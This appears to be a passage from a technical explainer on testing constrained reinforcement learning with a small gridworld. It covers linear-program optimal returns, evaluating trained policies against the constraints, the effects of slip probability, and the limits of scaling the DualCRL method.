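On a small grid, a linear program gives the best policy within the limits, so a designer can compare the trained agent with that policy. The following layout has unstable cells (U) in the fourth and eighth columns and a ridge of two cells (R) in the sixth. On the ridge, the agent may not choose "left" or "right".

```
.  .  .  .  .  R  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  R  .  .  .  .  .  .
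.  .  .  U  .  .  .  U  .  .  .  .
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

We forbid visits to the unstable cells and don't discount, so the program uses expected numbers of visits instead of densities. It has 148 unknowns, one for each of the four actions in each of the 37 cells where the agent can act. The unstable cells and the ridge each set some of these unknowns to zero.

To include a limit that requires a mix of actions, we also cap the probability of "right" at 70% in the cell directly below the ridge. Every route has to leave that cell to the right, into the open cell in the seventh column. When the agent chooses another action, its best option is to step left or up and come back, which takes two extra steps. It does this 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 times on average, so the cap adds about 0.86 steps.

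| Limits | Best expected return |
|---|---|
| None | −13 |
| Ridge only | −13 |
| Unstable cells only | −15 |
| Ridge and unstable cells | −17 |
| Ridge, unstable cells and the 70% cap | −17.86 |

The ridge adds no steps on its own, but it adds two once the unstable cells have forced the agent off the edge. A program that handles each constraint correctly by itself could still fail when they are combined, so the test should include both together.

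The cap is the hardest part for a value-based learner, because a deterministic policy can comply only by never choosing "right" in that cell, and then it never reaches the goal.

The linear program also gives the ideal penalties. The penalty for the cap is 2/0.7, or about 2.86, which is the difference in value between stepping right and stepping back. A learned penalty that settles near this number is good evidence that the training loop matches the theory.

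### Comparing trained policies with the optimum

For any trained policy, the flow equation gives the expected number of visits to every cell, which determines the exact return and the exact violation of each limit without sampling episodes. The remaining uncertainty comes from the random seed used in training.

Return alone can be misleading. The next table shows results for a policy that takes the best route and differs from the optimum only in how often it chooses "right" in the capped cell.

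| Probability of "right" | Expected return | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −17.00 | 30 points |
| 90% | −17.22 | 20 points |
| 70% | −17.86 | none |
| 50% | −19.00 | none |

A policy that returns more than −17.86 must be breaking a limit. Averages over seeds can also mislead. If one run ends at 90% and another at 50%, they average 70%, but the first breaks the cap and the second gives up more than a step. The designer should therefore report each run's return compared with the optimum, the share of runs that break any limit by more than a small tolerance, and the largest violation in any run.

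A result with no violations is stronger evidence when it comes from more seeds. If all of 10 runs comply, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If all of 100 comply, that figure falls to 3%. Evaluating several policies saved late in each run also helps, because when the penalty swings during training, the final policy may satisfy the limit by chance.

The designer also needs to check the action density bounds in cells that the agent never visits when it starts from S. On a grid, they can read the action probabilities in all 37 cells directly from the policy and compare them with the bounds.

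### Changing the slip probability

So far every move has succeeded. The designer can test how well the limits hold when moves can fail by letting the agent slide to either side of its chosen direction, with a total probability of 10%, and evaluating the same policies again without retraining.

Two routes both take 17 steps when nothing slips, so the test without slipping could not distinguish the policies that follow them. The first route stays in the second row except where it has to come down to pass the ridge, while the second returns to the edge whenever it can. A slide to one side would put the agent in the cliff or an unstable cell at five steps on the first route and eleven on the second. Each such slide has a probability of 5%, so at least one happens in about 23% of runs on the first route and 43% on the second, ignoring harmless slides that change the route.

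Slipping affects the constraints differently. The cap on "right" still holds, because sliding doesn't change how often the policy chooses an action. The ban on unstable cells fails. Whether the ridge constraint holds depends on how the designer defined the cost. In De Cooman and Suykens's experiment, the cost applies when the agent chooses "left" or "right", so sliding sideways after choosing "down" incurs no cost. If the cost applied to any actual sideways movement, every action on the ridge would have a positive mean cost, and the ridge cells would become dead ends.

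The designer should then solve the linear program again for the slippery grid and retrain the agent on it, to tell whether poor results come from the old policy coping badly with the change or from the training method coping badly with randomness. The new solution may also expose a loophole. Because sliding isn't penalized, an agent in the top ridge cell could keep choosing "up" against the wall until it slides across, and a strict enough limit on the unstable cells could make this worthwhile.

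It is harder to find a single policy that meets the limits at every slip probability in some range. Ma, Chen and colleagues show that strong duality generally fails when an agent has to satisfy constraints under the worst case of an uncertain model. The value program and the density program can then have different optima, and methods based on learned penalties may miss the best compliant policy. The earlier argument that a mixture of two policies' densities belongs to a third policy holds for one set of transition probabilities at a time. If the slip probability changes, the same mixture generally belongs to a different policy.

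### From 37 cells to larger environments

A failure on this grid would be informative because the environment is too simple to cause it, so the designer would have to look for the fault in the penalties, the density estimate or the learning rates. Success would be weaker evidence, since a larger environment would have several difficulties that the grid lacks.

A neural network's shared parameters can reintroduce the duality gap, and training the policy to satisfy a constraint in one state can change its behaviour in others. The density also becomes much harder to estimate as the number of state variables grows. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives 100 cells for the pendulum, but 10¹⁷ for a robot with 17 state variables, and no training run could visit more than a tiny share of them.

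Nobody can solve the linear program for a large environment with unknown transition probabilities, so the optimal return under the limits is also unknown. A designer who sees a low return can't tell whether the limits caused it or the training failed, and has to estimate violation rates from test episodes, which can miss rare events. The CarGoal experiment avoids these problems by reducing the simulator to 170 states, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on the original continuous task. De Cooman and Suykens name environments with more dimensions as the next step for DualCRL.
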